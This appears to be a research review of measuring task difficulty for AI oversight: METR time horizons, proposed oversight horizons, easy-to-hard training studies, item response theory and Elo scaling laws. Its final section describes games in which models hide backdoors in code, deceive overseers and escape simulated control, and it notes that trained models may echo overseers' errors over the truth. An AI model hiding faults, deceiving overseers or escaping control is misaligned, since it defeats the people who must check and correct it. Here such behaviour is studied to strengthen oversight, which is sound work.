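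Some of the recorded time has little to do with the task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may help explain a result in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

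There are also mismatches that adjusting the curve can't fix. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI systems can quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time, while the reverse can be true of simple spatial reasoning problems.

### What changed in 2026

As models began to complete most of METR's tasks, their horizons came to depend on a few long ones. In January, METR (2026) added tasks, repaired or removed others that were confusing or easy to cheat on, and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. In a March post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that human times were guessed more often for long tasks than for short ones. Claude Opus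 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The latest revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and adds much longer tasks. The best models now complete some that would take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among these models and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, compared with the seven months that Kwa and colleagues measured from 2019 to 2025.

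The revision also covers work that no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers rate the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, although they placed newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR can estimate how long a person needs to design an evaluation, but it has to ask experts whether a model has succeeded. This raises the same difficulties as *TASTE*, in which experienced researchers often disagreed about proposals.

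### Equal length, unequal success

If human time measured difficulty well, a model would succeed about equally often on tasks of similar length. METR reports a direct test of this with OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and so should succeed about half the time on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, then with six attempts at each, METR's current practice, only about 3% of tasks would have shown six successes or six failures. Factors other than length therefore accounted for most of what made a task hard for GPT-5.

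Evidence from ordinary work supports the same conclusion, though less directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers handed to AI agents. Without help, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, highlights that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model.

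Only the 46% is a success rate for tasks of two to four hours. The 79% and 25% are rates for two kinds of work, whose tasks may be shorter or longer. If checks on training runs tend to be short and inference code takes days, length could explain much of the difference between those two rates. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to compare the two kinds of work on tasks of equal length.

The 46% allows a rough comparison with METR's results. If agents complete slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's research is probably two or three hours, while the best models reach about 40 hours on METR's suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at 80% reliability. It compares a horizon of 26.7 hours with one from OpenAI's internal data that is 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. But Naam extrapolated the 26.7-hour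 figure from a general index of AI capability, and METR did not measure it.

Critics have also raised the problem of impossible tasks, which Naam discusses in an addendum. METR made sure that a person could complete each task in its original suite, but a researcher at a company may ask for something that can't be done. If a quarter of all requests were impossible, no agent could reach an 80% success rate at any task length.

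The success rates in OpenAI's earlier report, from September, depend heavily on what counts as success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, adds that the report's success charts excluded uncertain outcomes. If, for example, 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were uncertain, the chart would show 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. The uncertain tasks are probably the most interesting for oversight, because someone with a reason to find out whether the agent had succeeded could not tell.

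### Why use time at all

Despite these problems, time combines two advantages that the other definitions don't. An hour means the same thing in chemistry and in law, and people don't need technical knowledge to understand it. A manager who has never heard of a benchmark knows what it means to hand over a day's work, but would need an explanation of the scale to understand a statistical difficulty of 1.3.

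Time can also measure the difficulty of open-ended work. The error rates in the sandwiching and debate experiments came from multiple-choice questions, but real projects rarely take that form. OpenAI could sort its researchers' requests by estimated human time without rewriting them as test questions.

The third advantage is that timing one competent person is enough to measure a task's length. IRT has to estimate difficulties from the results of many respondents, so one model's score can change when others join the data. Kwa and colleagues calculate each model's horizon separately. This is especially useful at the frontier, where only a handful of models can do the hardest tasks.

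Over a wide enough range, time does predict success. Across tasks from a second to many hours, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' success rates. That is compatible with GPT-5's uneven results, just as height predicts weight well in a group of toddlers and adults but much less well among adults within an inch of each other's height. An experimenter who needs a clearly easier set of tasks and a clearly harder one can reasonably use ten-minute and ten-hour tasks. But human time is a poor basis for choosing between two three-hour tasks, or for assuming that either is hard to check.

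### Two four-hour tasks

Suppose an AI agent searches the login systems of two websites for a way to get in without a password. Each search would take a security expert four hours. For the first website, the agent gives the overseer a list of commands that it says will bypass the login. She runs them on a test copy and knows within ten minutes if they work. For the second, the agent reports that there is no way in. Unless it supplies other evidence, the overseer can check this only by searching the system herself for four hours, and she may miss a flaw that the agent also missed.

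Both tasks have the same length on METR's scale, but one takes 24 times as long to check. In an eight-hour day, the overseer could check 48 reports of the first kind, which represent 192 hours of expert work. She could check only two of the second kind, and would save no time by using the agent. The assignment was the same in both cases and the checking time depended on the answer, so she could not have predicted that time from even a full description of the task.

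METR's test on its own code is one of the few studies that timed both doing and checking. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score a submission, and contractors took 8. Every change was quicker to score than to make, but the saving was small for a maintainer who could have made the change in five minutes. Contractors seemed to save far more time, since the same changes took them over an hour. But their scores were much less consistent, with correlations of 50% to 60%, compared with 88% to 91% for maintainers. Checking was easy for the contractors if measured by time alone, but their disagreement suggests that many of their verdicts were wrong.

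### From a capability horizon to an oversight horizon

METR measures a capability horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. An oversight horizon would be the longest task length at which a specified overseer, given a specified time to check, can judge the model's answers with a specified accuracy. A better model has a longer capability horizon, but its oversight horizon may be shorter if its remaining mistakes are harder to spot. A better checking tool can lengthen the oversight horizon without any change to the model. A model with a capability horizon of a week could have an oversight horizon of ten minutes or several months, and METR's success rates would not show which.

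To estimate an oversight horizon, an experimenter would need tasks with a wide range of known lengths and several of the model's answers to each, some right and some wrong. The experimenter would also need a reliable score for every answer, hidden from the overseers. The overseers would then accept or reject the answers under fixed time limits, such as ten minutes and one hour.

Overall accuracy would be misleading because, as in open consultancy, an overseer who accepted every answer would match the model's accuracy. The experimenter therefore has to record separately how many wrong answers overseers catch and how many right ones they reject.

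Suppose that overseers with ten minutes per answer catch 90% of a model's wrong answers to 15-minute tasks and 60% of its wrong answers to four-hour tasks, and reject few right answers to either. A curve like METR's through those two points crosses 80% at about 53 minutes. This would be the overseers' oversight horizon for the model, at an 80% catch rate and with ten minutes to check.

Collecting such data seems feasible. With 50 tasks, four answers per task, three overseers per answer and a one-hour limit on each check, the checking would take at most 600 hours. Kwa and colleagues' records of people doing the tasks cover 2,529 hours.

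The results might not form a usable curve. The two login reports have the same solving time, and if most solving times include tasks that differ this much, an average catch rate would describe few of them. Catch rates might not even fall as solving time increases, and then there would be no horizon to find. In either case, the experimenter could replace solving time with the time a specified overseer needs to judge each answer with a specified accuracy. That time would be ten minutes for the first login report and at least four hours for the second.

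## Human ratings and item response theory: two studies of training on easy tasks

All the methods discussed so far need an overseer who judges the hard work itself. If a model trained only on tasks that people can label did predictably well on tasks that they can't, developers could skip that step during training. Bowkis and colleagues list this approach, called easy-to-hard generalisation, as one of two ways to train an agent for work that people can't supervise reliably. The other is to use oversight protocols such as debate. They doubt that easy-to-hard generalisation is predictable, and add that the agent would have to keep performing well after moving from training to real use.

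Two studies trained models on easy tasks and measured their performance on hard ones, but they defined "hard" differently and came to nearly opposite conclusions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, judged difficulty mostly by what questions demand of people, and found that easy training data worked almost as well as hard data. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty with item response theory (IRT) fitted to AI models, and found that training on easy questions did little to improve performance on hard ones.

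### A weak model's errors as the definition

Burns and colleagues took a parallel approach in their weak-to-strong experiments, which don't require anyone to sort tasks by difficulty. They trained a small model on the reference answers to half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and trained a strong model on those labels. In effect, a question was hard if the small model got it wrong. The small model's mistakes are only a stand-in for human ones, and a strong model may be able to avoid copying them more easily. Future models will have been trained on a great deal of human writing, which may make human errors easier for them to imitate.

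Burns and colleagues also ran two experiments that come closer to training on easy tasks. In one, they kept only the labels the small model was most confident about, between 5% and 20% of each class. This helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but not when accuracy reached 70% to 80%. In the other, they trained models on chess puzzles up to a chosen difficulty rating. Models trained on easy puzzles beat models without this training on the whole test set, but not on the hard puzzles. The models without puzzle training were already fairly strong because their original training data included many games between good players.

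### Easy and hard by human measures

Hase and colleagues used seven measures of difficulty. Six concern what a question demands of people: its grade level, an expert's rating from 1 to 3, the kind of thinking it requires (from remembering to evaluating), the number of words in the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is based on how little probability four small language models gave to the right answer.

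These measures correlated only weakly with one another, so a question hard by one measure may be easy by another. They all seemed to capture something about difficulty, though, because the main model, Meta's Llama-2-70b, generally did worse on questions that a measure classed as harder. But none of the six human measures records whether people got a question right.

For the two length measures and the model-based one, the easiest 30% of questions counted as easy and the hardest 30% as hard. Hase and colleagues set the other cut-offs by hand. They then compared three scores on the hard questions:

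supervision gap recovered = (score after easy training − score without training) / (score after hard training − score without training)

This is the gap recovered, except that the lower baseline is the strong model's score without training instead of the weak supervisor's score. Hase and colleagues chose this baseline because a strong model without training can score much higher than a weak model with training.

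In the main experiments, "training" meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. The table gives the results for Llama-2-70b on four sets of questions: ARC (school science), part of MMLU (science, mathematics and computing), StrategyQA (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

| Questions | Measure | Easy | Hard | Supervision gap recovered (95% interval) |
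|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 3–5 | 8 | 96% (86% to 106%) |
| ARC | Expert rating | 1 | 3 | 98% (62% to 134%) |
| ARC | Kind of thinking | Levels 1–2 | Levels 4–5 | 100% (80% to 120%) |
| MMLU | Level of study | High school | College | 97% (38% to 156%) |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 1–2 | 4–5 | 72% (−21% to 165%) |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 2–3 | 6–11 | 79% (19% to 139%) |

Hase and colleagues summarise this as a recovery of 70% to 100%. The estimates for ARC by school grade and kind of thinking are fairly precise, but the last three are not. On StrategyQA, the data are consistent with easy examples being anywhere from useless to better than hard ones.

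Some of these percentages also refer to small gaps. On the full range of ARC questions, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy from 85.9% to 91.8%, and on MMLU from 48.3% to 56.8%. On GSM8K, eight examples raised it from 4.8% to 56.2%. Eight examples can hardly have taught the model arithmetic. Hase and colleagues think that examples draw out knowledge the model already has, but much of the rise on GSM8K may come from seeing how to lay out the steps and state an answer, which easy problems demonstrate as well as hard ones. They tested whether format could explain the gains on MMLU and StrategyQA, using trivially simple questions in the same format, and concluded that format alone was not enough, but they did not report the same test for GSM8K.

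It's also doubtful that most of these questions were hard for anyone who might label them. An educated adult can answer most science questions for 13-year-olds, and can solve an eight-step school problem with some care. Only the college questions are plausibly beyond an ordinary labeller, and for those, the estimate is 97% but the true figure could be as low as 38%. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they could only test questions that people had already labelled reliably. Their results may not extend to problems that nobody can label, such as open scientific questions.

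The model recovered less of the gap when the difference in difficulty was larger. It recovered 74% of the gap on college questions when the examples were eighth-grade science questions, and 57% when they were third-grade questions. If the gap on the college questions was about as wide as on all of MMLU, this drop is about 1.4 points of accuracy, or nine of the 603 college questions. The drop from 97% with high-school examples to 74% with eighth-grade ones is harder to interpret, because the high-school examples came from MMLU, like the test questions, and the eighth-grade ones came from ARC.

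Easy data can even be the better choice if hard data is expensive or unreliable. Hase and colleagues simulated labellers who made twice as many mistakes on hard questions as on easy ones. When the error rates were 10% on easy MMLU questions and 20% on hard ones, training on the easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on the hard ones did. Overseers' labels similarly become less reliable as tasks get harder. But the simulation varied only how many labels were wrong, and real labellers' mistakes also follow patterns that a model can learn.

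### Ten levels of difficulty, according to models

The five earlier studies that Kordi and colleagues compare reached conflicting results. Two favoured easy training data and two favoured hard data. The fifth, *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024), found that training worked best when the training and test questions were about equally difficult. Kordi and colleagues suspected that human judgements of difficulty were one reason for the disagreement, so they decided not to use them.

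They took their data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public website that had run the same tests on thousands of open models. For each of six datasets, they had a record of which questions each of 4,354 to 5,870 models had answered correctly. They fitted the Rasch model to these records, then sorted each dataset's questions by difficulty into ten equal bins.

More elaborate IRT models did worse. One of them allowed for questions that even the best respondents may fail. It placed questions that no AI model had answered correctly in the middle of the scale, because it could fit those failures without assigning the questions a high difficulty. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the simpler Rasch model, if the same respondents answer every question, a question's difficulty rises steadily as its share of right answers falls. The ten bins are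 therefore close to a ranking by error rate, based on the errors of thousands of AI models instead of the overseer's.

This ranking agreed poorly with human measures. The highest correlations were 0.56, with answer length on competition mathematics, and 0.49, with the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K. But the correlation with reasoning steps was −0.08 on competition mathematics, and the correlation with answer length was −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For example, the hardest bin of ARC includes a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. A college question about classifying an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group between two molecules was in the easiest bin of MMLU-Pro.

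Kordi and colleagues then trained seven models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time. They updated all of a model's parameters and compared its accuracy on the other nine bins with its accuracy before training. The gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance, sometimes turning into losses. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest bin improved the largest model on easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly and was poor from the middle of the scale upwards. Training on the hardest bins of BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, made that model worse at easy ones. On ARC, training on any bin barely changed accuracy. On GSM8K, some of the benefit carried over between bins for Alibaba's models, but hardly any did for Meta's.

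Some of these results may have little to do with difficulty. A bin contains about 1,200 questions in MMLU-Pro but only 117 in ARC and 76 in MuSR, a set of long mystery stories. Kordi and colleagues dropped two other datasets from the main analysis because their bins had fewer than 55 questions, too few for the models to learn from, and MuSR's bins are not much larger. Training can also make models worse at any level of difficulty. When the researchers trained models on the solutions supplied with the competition mathematics problems, all the models got significantly worse, so the researchers replaced these solutions with correct ones that the models had written.

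### One result, four yardsticks

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured success differently. Suppose a model answers 60% of hard questions correctly without training, 63% after training on easy questions and 64% after training on hard ones. By Hase and colleagues' formula, easy training recovered 75% of the gap, because it gained three of the four percentage points that hard training gained. Kordi and colleagues would record the same result as a gain of three percentage points, which would look small on a chart of improvements.

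There are two other possible baselines. Burns and colleagues would use the weak supervisor's score, which might be 50%. Ding and colleagues compared each model with one trained on the same number of questions of mixed difficulty, and that model might score 64%.

| Yardstick | Scores | Result of easy training |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues: share of the gap from no training to hard training | 60%, 63%, 64% | 75% |
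| Kordi and colleagues: gain over no training | 60%, 63% | +3 points |
| Burns and colleagues: share of the gap from the weak supervisor to hard training | 50%, 63%, 64% | 93% |
| Ding and colleagues: difference from mixed training | 64%, 63% | −1 point |

Ten of the 13 points behind the 93% were there before any training. The 75% depends on a narrow gap. It would have been 60% if training on hard tasks had scored 65%, which would have taken about six more correct answers on the 603-question test.

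A high percentage can also accompany a large loss in accuracy. A model that scores 5% without training, 41% after easy training and 56% after hard training has recovered 71% of the gap, about the same share as in the first case. But a developer who could only label easy questions would lose 15 points of accuracy instead of one.

We can't convert Kordi and colleagues' results into shares of a gap because one of the three scores is missing. They trained on every question in a bin, which left no unseen questions from that bin to test how much hard training improves performance on equally hard questions. On ARC, training produced little gain whichever bin they used, which suggests that hard training failed too. If only easy-to-hard transfer had failed, hard training would have helped and easy training would not.

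### What else the two studies changed

The two studies also differed in how far apart their easy and hard questions were, by more than the number of bins suggests. Suppose a human measure has a correlation of 0.3 with difficulty for models, and both follow a bell curve. The easiest and hardest 30% of questions by the human measure then differ by an average of 0.7 standard deviations in their difficulty for models. The easiest and hardest tenths by the models' own ranking differ by 3.5 standard deviations, five times as much. Kordi and colleagues also suggest this explanation, noting that groups based on human measures overlap in how difficult they are for models. The decline from 74% to 57% that Hase and colleagues found with easier examples is at least consistent with it.

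The two studies also used different training methods. Hase and colleagues mainly put a few examples in the prompt of a model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Kordi and colleagues updated all the parameters of models that had already been trained to follow instructions, and these models probably had less to gain. When Hase and colleagues updated part of the model instead of using a prompt, recovery stayed between 70% and 100% on three datasets but was worse on GSM8K. This suggests that the training method accounts for some of the disagreement.

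The choice between human and model-based difficulty may matter less than Kordi and colleagues suppose. Hase and colleagues' seventh measure was model-based, and easy training did well by that measure too. For mathematics competitions, Ding and colleagues estimated difficulty from the percentage of contestants who had solved each problem, divided the problems into seven levels and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on one level at a time. The benefit was greatest when training and test problems were about equally difficult, as in Kordi and colleagues' study, even though these difficulties came from people. Both this study and Kordi and colleagues' used narrow difficulty levels and training that changes the model's parameters.

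No one has yet changed these factors one at a time. A useful first step would be to rerun Hase and colleagues' comparison using Kordi and colleagues' bins, setting aside some questions in each bin for testing. If easy examples still recovered most of the gap, the measure of difficulty would not be the explanation.

### Difficulty for models and difficulty for people

The choice of measure also matters for oversight because it determines what the experiment tests. Developers will train on easy questions because overseers can label them correctly. If overseers can label a question that most models get wrong, such as the one about the rolling ball, it belongs in the training set, but Kordi and colleagues would put it among the hardest questions. Their results are good evidence about how to choose training data when all the labels are reliable, but they don't show what happens when a model trains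 on everything its overseers can label.

IRT doesn't remove this dependence on who took the test. If 90% of adults and 20% of models answer the ball question correctly, and every respondent has an ability of 0, the Rasch formula gives the question a difficulty of −2.2 for adults and 1.4 for models. Each number is correct for its own group. Combining the data would not help much, because with 5,000 models and 50 adults, the joint estimate would be almost the same as the estimate from the models alone.

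Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, measured how far such estimates diverge. They had answers from 1,000 crowd workers to questions about whether one sentence implies another and whether a film review is positive. They then trained 1,000 small neural networks on each task, varying the amount of training data and corrupting some labels so that the networks would differ in ability. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for networks was between 0.33 and 0.50, depending on the task and type of network. When they split the crowd workers in half and estimated difficulty separately from each half, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.99, so noise in the human data can't explain the disagreement between people and networks.

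Later studies still found only modest agreement between language models and people, although Lalor and colleagues had expected more sophisticated models to agree better. In *RIDE* (2025), difficulties fitted to the responses of 35 models had a correlation of 0.34 with human ratings of mathematics problems, which fell to 0.28 with only 11 models from one family. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared models' confidence in the right answer with real test-takers' results. The correlations were highest on one set of reading questions, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. On some other tests, models were more confident about questions that people found harder.

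Kordi and colleagues checked the stability of their ranking by recomputing it with a random quarter of the models, and the correlation with the full ranking was at least 0.998. That quarter still included over 1,000 of the 4,354 models, all from the same leaderboard, so the check shows that they had enough models, but not that a different kind of respondent would produce the same order. They also found that two newer models outside the original pool did worse on the harder bins, so the ranking seems to apply to other language models. This makes it relevant when the overseer is a language model, and it would be a reasonable starting point for an experiment like Kenton and colleagues', where a weak model was the judge.

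Models and people may agree more about difficulty than Kordi and colleagues' correlations suggest, because question length and school grade are crude measures of human difficulty. Ding and colleagues asked people which of two questions was harder and took the majority view of five participants for each pair. The majority view matched the order of difficulty for models on 94% of pairs from GSM8K and about 74% from ARC, compared with 50% for guessing. Many participants said the ARC questions were hard to rank. But the GSM8K result suggests that people who compare two problems directly notice something that counting the steps misses. These comparisons still measure which problem people think is harder, and people may be wrong about which one they would fail.

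A faulty reference answer can also make a question look difficult. Cui and colleagues used an AI model to propose reasons why some questions are harder than others for thousands of models. On GSM8K, the reference answers to about 1% of the test questions contained an error or contradiction. These questions were 3.7 units harder than the rest on the Rasch scale, which cuts a model's odds of a "correct" answer by a factor of about 40. Kordi and colleagues found only five mislabelled questions in their hardest GSM8K bin, less than 4% of it, so such errors don't explain their overall results. In an oversight experiment, though, these questions would penalise overseers who noticed the error.

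### Fitting the scale to overseers

Using IRT to measure difficulty for overseers would require many answers from them. Researchers usually fit these models to hundreds or thousands of people who answer at most 100 questions each. In the Rasch model, if n people answer a question, the standard error of its difficulty is at least 2/√n. GPQA had three non-experts answer each question, which makes the minimum error 1.15 units, enough to confuse a question that half of people get right with one that a quarter get right. With 100 people per question, the minimum is 0.2, but at half an hour per answer, GPQA's 448 questions would take 22,400 hours. Sorting questions roughly into easy and hard would require fewer answers. Sixteen people per question would reduce the minimum error to about half a unit and the total time to about 3,600 hours.

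Easy2Hard-Bench shows how to avoid much of this cost by using records that people have already created. Besides three datasets with difficulties fitted to models, it has three that rely on human results:

- About 4,000 problems from American mathematics competitions, with the percentage of contestants who solved each one.
- About 7,700 programming problems from the website Codeforces, with records of users' attempts.
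- About 77,000 chess puzzles from the website Lichess, with difficulty ratings from a system related to Elo.

These are real successes and failures, which none of Hase and colleagues' six human measures provide. But contestants choose to enter, and a problem that 30% of them solve might be too hard for almost everyone who labels data for a living. Contestants also differ between competitions, so a problem that 30% solve in a contest for younger pupils may be much easier than one that 30% solve in an invitational final. And all three records measure solving problems rather than checking solutions.

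IRT can model how hard answers are to check if the items are answers instead of questions. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) did this with 17 language models that graded students' short answers. It estimated each model's grading ability and each answer's difficulty, meaning how hard the answer was to grade correctly. The ability estimates were very stable, but the difficulty estimates were noisier, as one would expect with only 17 grades per answer.

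The same design could work with human overseers who judge AI systems' answers under fixed conditions. Fitting correct and incorrect answers separately would be sensible, because a single ability parameter can't describe an overseer who accepts every answer. Groups with different backgrounds, such as chemists and lawyers, may also need separate scales, and therefore separate sets of easy questions.

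With such a scale, the experimenter could test the original idea. The overseers would label questions that are easy for them, and the experimenter would train a model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. The experimenter would then test the model on questions that are hard for the overseers to see how well the training transferred.

### Where truth and opinion part ways

Hard questions can differ from easy ones in more than difficulty. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity, using easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. They used it to tell right solutions from wrong ones on harder tasks, such as school mathematics problems. In some tests, they randomly picked one of the two solutions and added a distracting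 feature to it, such as a note that a character in the prompt agreed with it.

The most noticeable of these features lowered accuracy, and none of the existing methods tried was reliable across the tests. Combining training on easy tasks with methods that use no labels helped only sometimes. Another test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no right answer. A good method would give these opinions a middling score, but no method did reliably well on this test either. A difficulty scale would not reveal either problem, because a question's position on the scale doesn't show which features the model has learned to rely on.

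On questions selected to be easy for overseers, the overseers' opinion nearly always matches the truth. Suppose overseers label these questions with 95% accuracy. A model that always gives the true answer will match 95% of their labels, while a model that predicts what the overseers would say can match all of them, so training slightly favours the second model. If the same overseers are right about only 40% of the hard questions, that model will be right about only 40% of them too.

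## Elo ratings: measuring the gap between overseer and system

A question that an overseer could label correctly on her own may become hard once a capable AI system tries to mislead her. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the system's strength instead of the task's difficulty. They treat oversight as a game that either the overseer or the system wins, and rate both sides using Elo, a method borrowed from chess. They use these ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a far more capable system.

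### How Elo ratings work

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised his ratings for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted them in 1960. Each player has a single number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result. Leaving draws aside, the usual formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

If A leads by 400 points, the power of ten is 10^(−1), or 0.1, and A's chance of winning is 1/1.1, or 91%, which is odds of 10 to 1. Another 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, to 100 to 1. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. The number 400 is a convention. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction the same.

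The Elo formula is the Rasch formula in other units, with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks AI-built artifacts by making them compete, converts one unit on the Rasch scale to 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) derives the Bradley-Terry model from the Rasch model. Under the Rasch model, if two people take the same test and exactly one passes, the odds on which one passed depend only on their abilities, because the test's difficulty cancels out. This is convenient for ranking people, but it means the ranking contains no information about how hard the test was.

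### Rating the debaters

Oversight researchers first applied Elo ratings to the supervised system alone. Khan and colleagues rated 20 AI debaters by how often an AI judge chose their answers, a method that requires no reference answers. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, but in consultancy, more persuasive consultants led to worse judgements. Kenton and colleagues found only a slight benefit from higher-rated debaters, mainly on questions about an article that the judge could not read. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes a similar score for the AI systems in other protocols, to help researchers extrapolate how well a protocol will work as those systems improve.

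A debater's rating doesn't measure the judge, though. Engels and colleagues gave every model two ratings in each game, one for oversight and one for deception. They had 14 language models play both roles against one another, and chose the ratings that best fitted the results.

### How oversight and deception grow with capability

They then compared these ratings with each model's general capability, for which they used its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected the relation to have three parts:

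- Below some level of general capability, a model can't really play, and its rating in the game is flat. Engels and colleagues compare this to a toddler who cannot make legal chess moves.
- Above that level, the rating in the game rises in a straight line. A slope of 0.5 means that 100 points of general rating bring 50 points in the game.
- Once a model plays as well as anyone can, its rating is flat again. Perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are.

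They checked this on a counting game in which two players take turns to say between one and four consecutive numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. Weak models failed to play properly. Among better models, performance rose steadily with capability, then levelled off among the best.

The four oversight games had different combinations of slopes. The table's last column gives the estimated success of oversight when the supervised system's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's, with the best number of intermediate steps (explained below).

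| Game | The overseer's task | Ratings as general capability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly working against the group | Both rise, oversight faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AI systems have argued | Oversight rises, deception barely changes | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault deliberately hidden in a program | Oversight barely changes, deception rises steeply | 10.0% |
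| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | Oversight rises faster than deception | 9.4% |

Backdoor Code and Wargames have nearly the same success rate for opposite reasons. In Backdoor Code, overseers beat systems of equal general capability, but they lose this advantage because deception improves faster than oversight. In Wargames, oversight improves faster, but the AI systems often escaped to begin with. If overseers and supervised systems both became more capable while the gap stayed at 400 points, oversight would succeed less often in Backdoor Code and more often in Wargames.

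### Nested oversight

A 400-point gap may be easier to oversee in smaller steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' success probabilities.

Each additional step makes the individual contests easier but adds another chance to fail. The table applies their formula to games in which both slopes are 1.

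| Overseer's lead over a system of equal general rating | General gap to the target | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 9% | 6% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 400 points | 400 | 50% | 58% | 56% | 44% |
| 400 points | 1,200 | 1% | 6% | 13% | 19% |

In the first row, the overseer has only a 50% chance against an equal, so no step succeeds more than half of the time, and each added step lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. Engels and colleagues conclude that a single step is best in games that favour the supervised system. In games that favour the overseer, the best number of steps grows with the gap. When the overseer's lead is very large, the best number approaches one step for every 174 points, or one unit on the Rasch scale. That is about two steps for a gap of 400 and nine for a gap of 1,500.

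Intermediate steps help only if oversight and deception both improve with capability. Inserting stronger overseers gains nothing if they are no better at the game, or if stronger systems are no better at deceiving, since the first overseer then already faces as hard an opponent as the last. This fits the result for Backdoor Code, where oversight ratings hardly rose. According to Engels and colleagues' online summary, it was the only one of the four games in which the best number of steps did not increase with the gap. Even with the best number of steps, success in all four games fell quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

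Multiplying the probabilities assumes that failures at different steps are independent. Two steps that each succeed 76% of the time will both succeed 58% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but 76% of the time if the same blind spot causes both failures. The calculation also assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won, but catching a fault the model hid in one program doesn't make it a loyal supervisor of its successor. The second assumption seems weaker to me, and it makes the estimates too optimistic.

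### What one number hides

Like an average error rate, an oversight rating doesn't show which questions the overseer gets wrong. In Debate, the rating covers 20 questions from each of four datasets, so two judges with the same rating could have opposite strengths. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that a model with one number per player fits poorly even in computer chess, based on matches between about 200 programs.

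Ratings for the supervised system have the same weakness. Khan and colleagues' debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) calculated separate ratings for debaters that agreed with the answer they had to defend and debaters that didn't, and found that those that agreed were more persuasive. A rating can also reflect superficial features such as length. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for longer arguments, the debaters got higher ratings from the AI judge.

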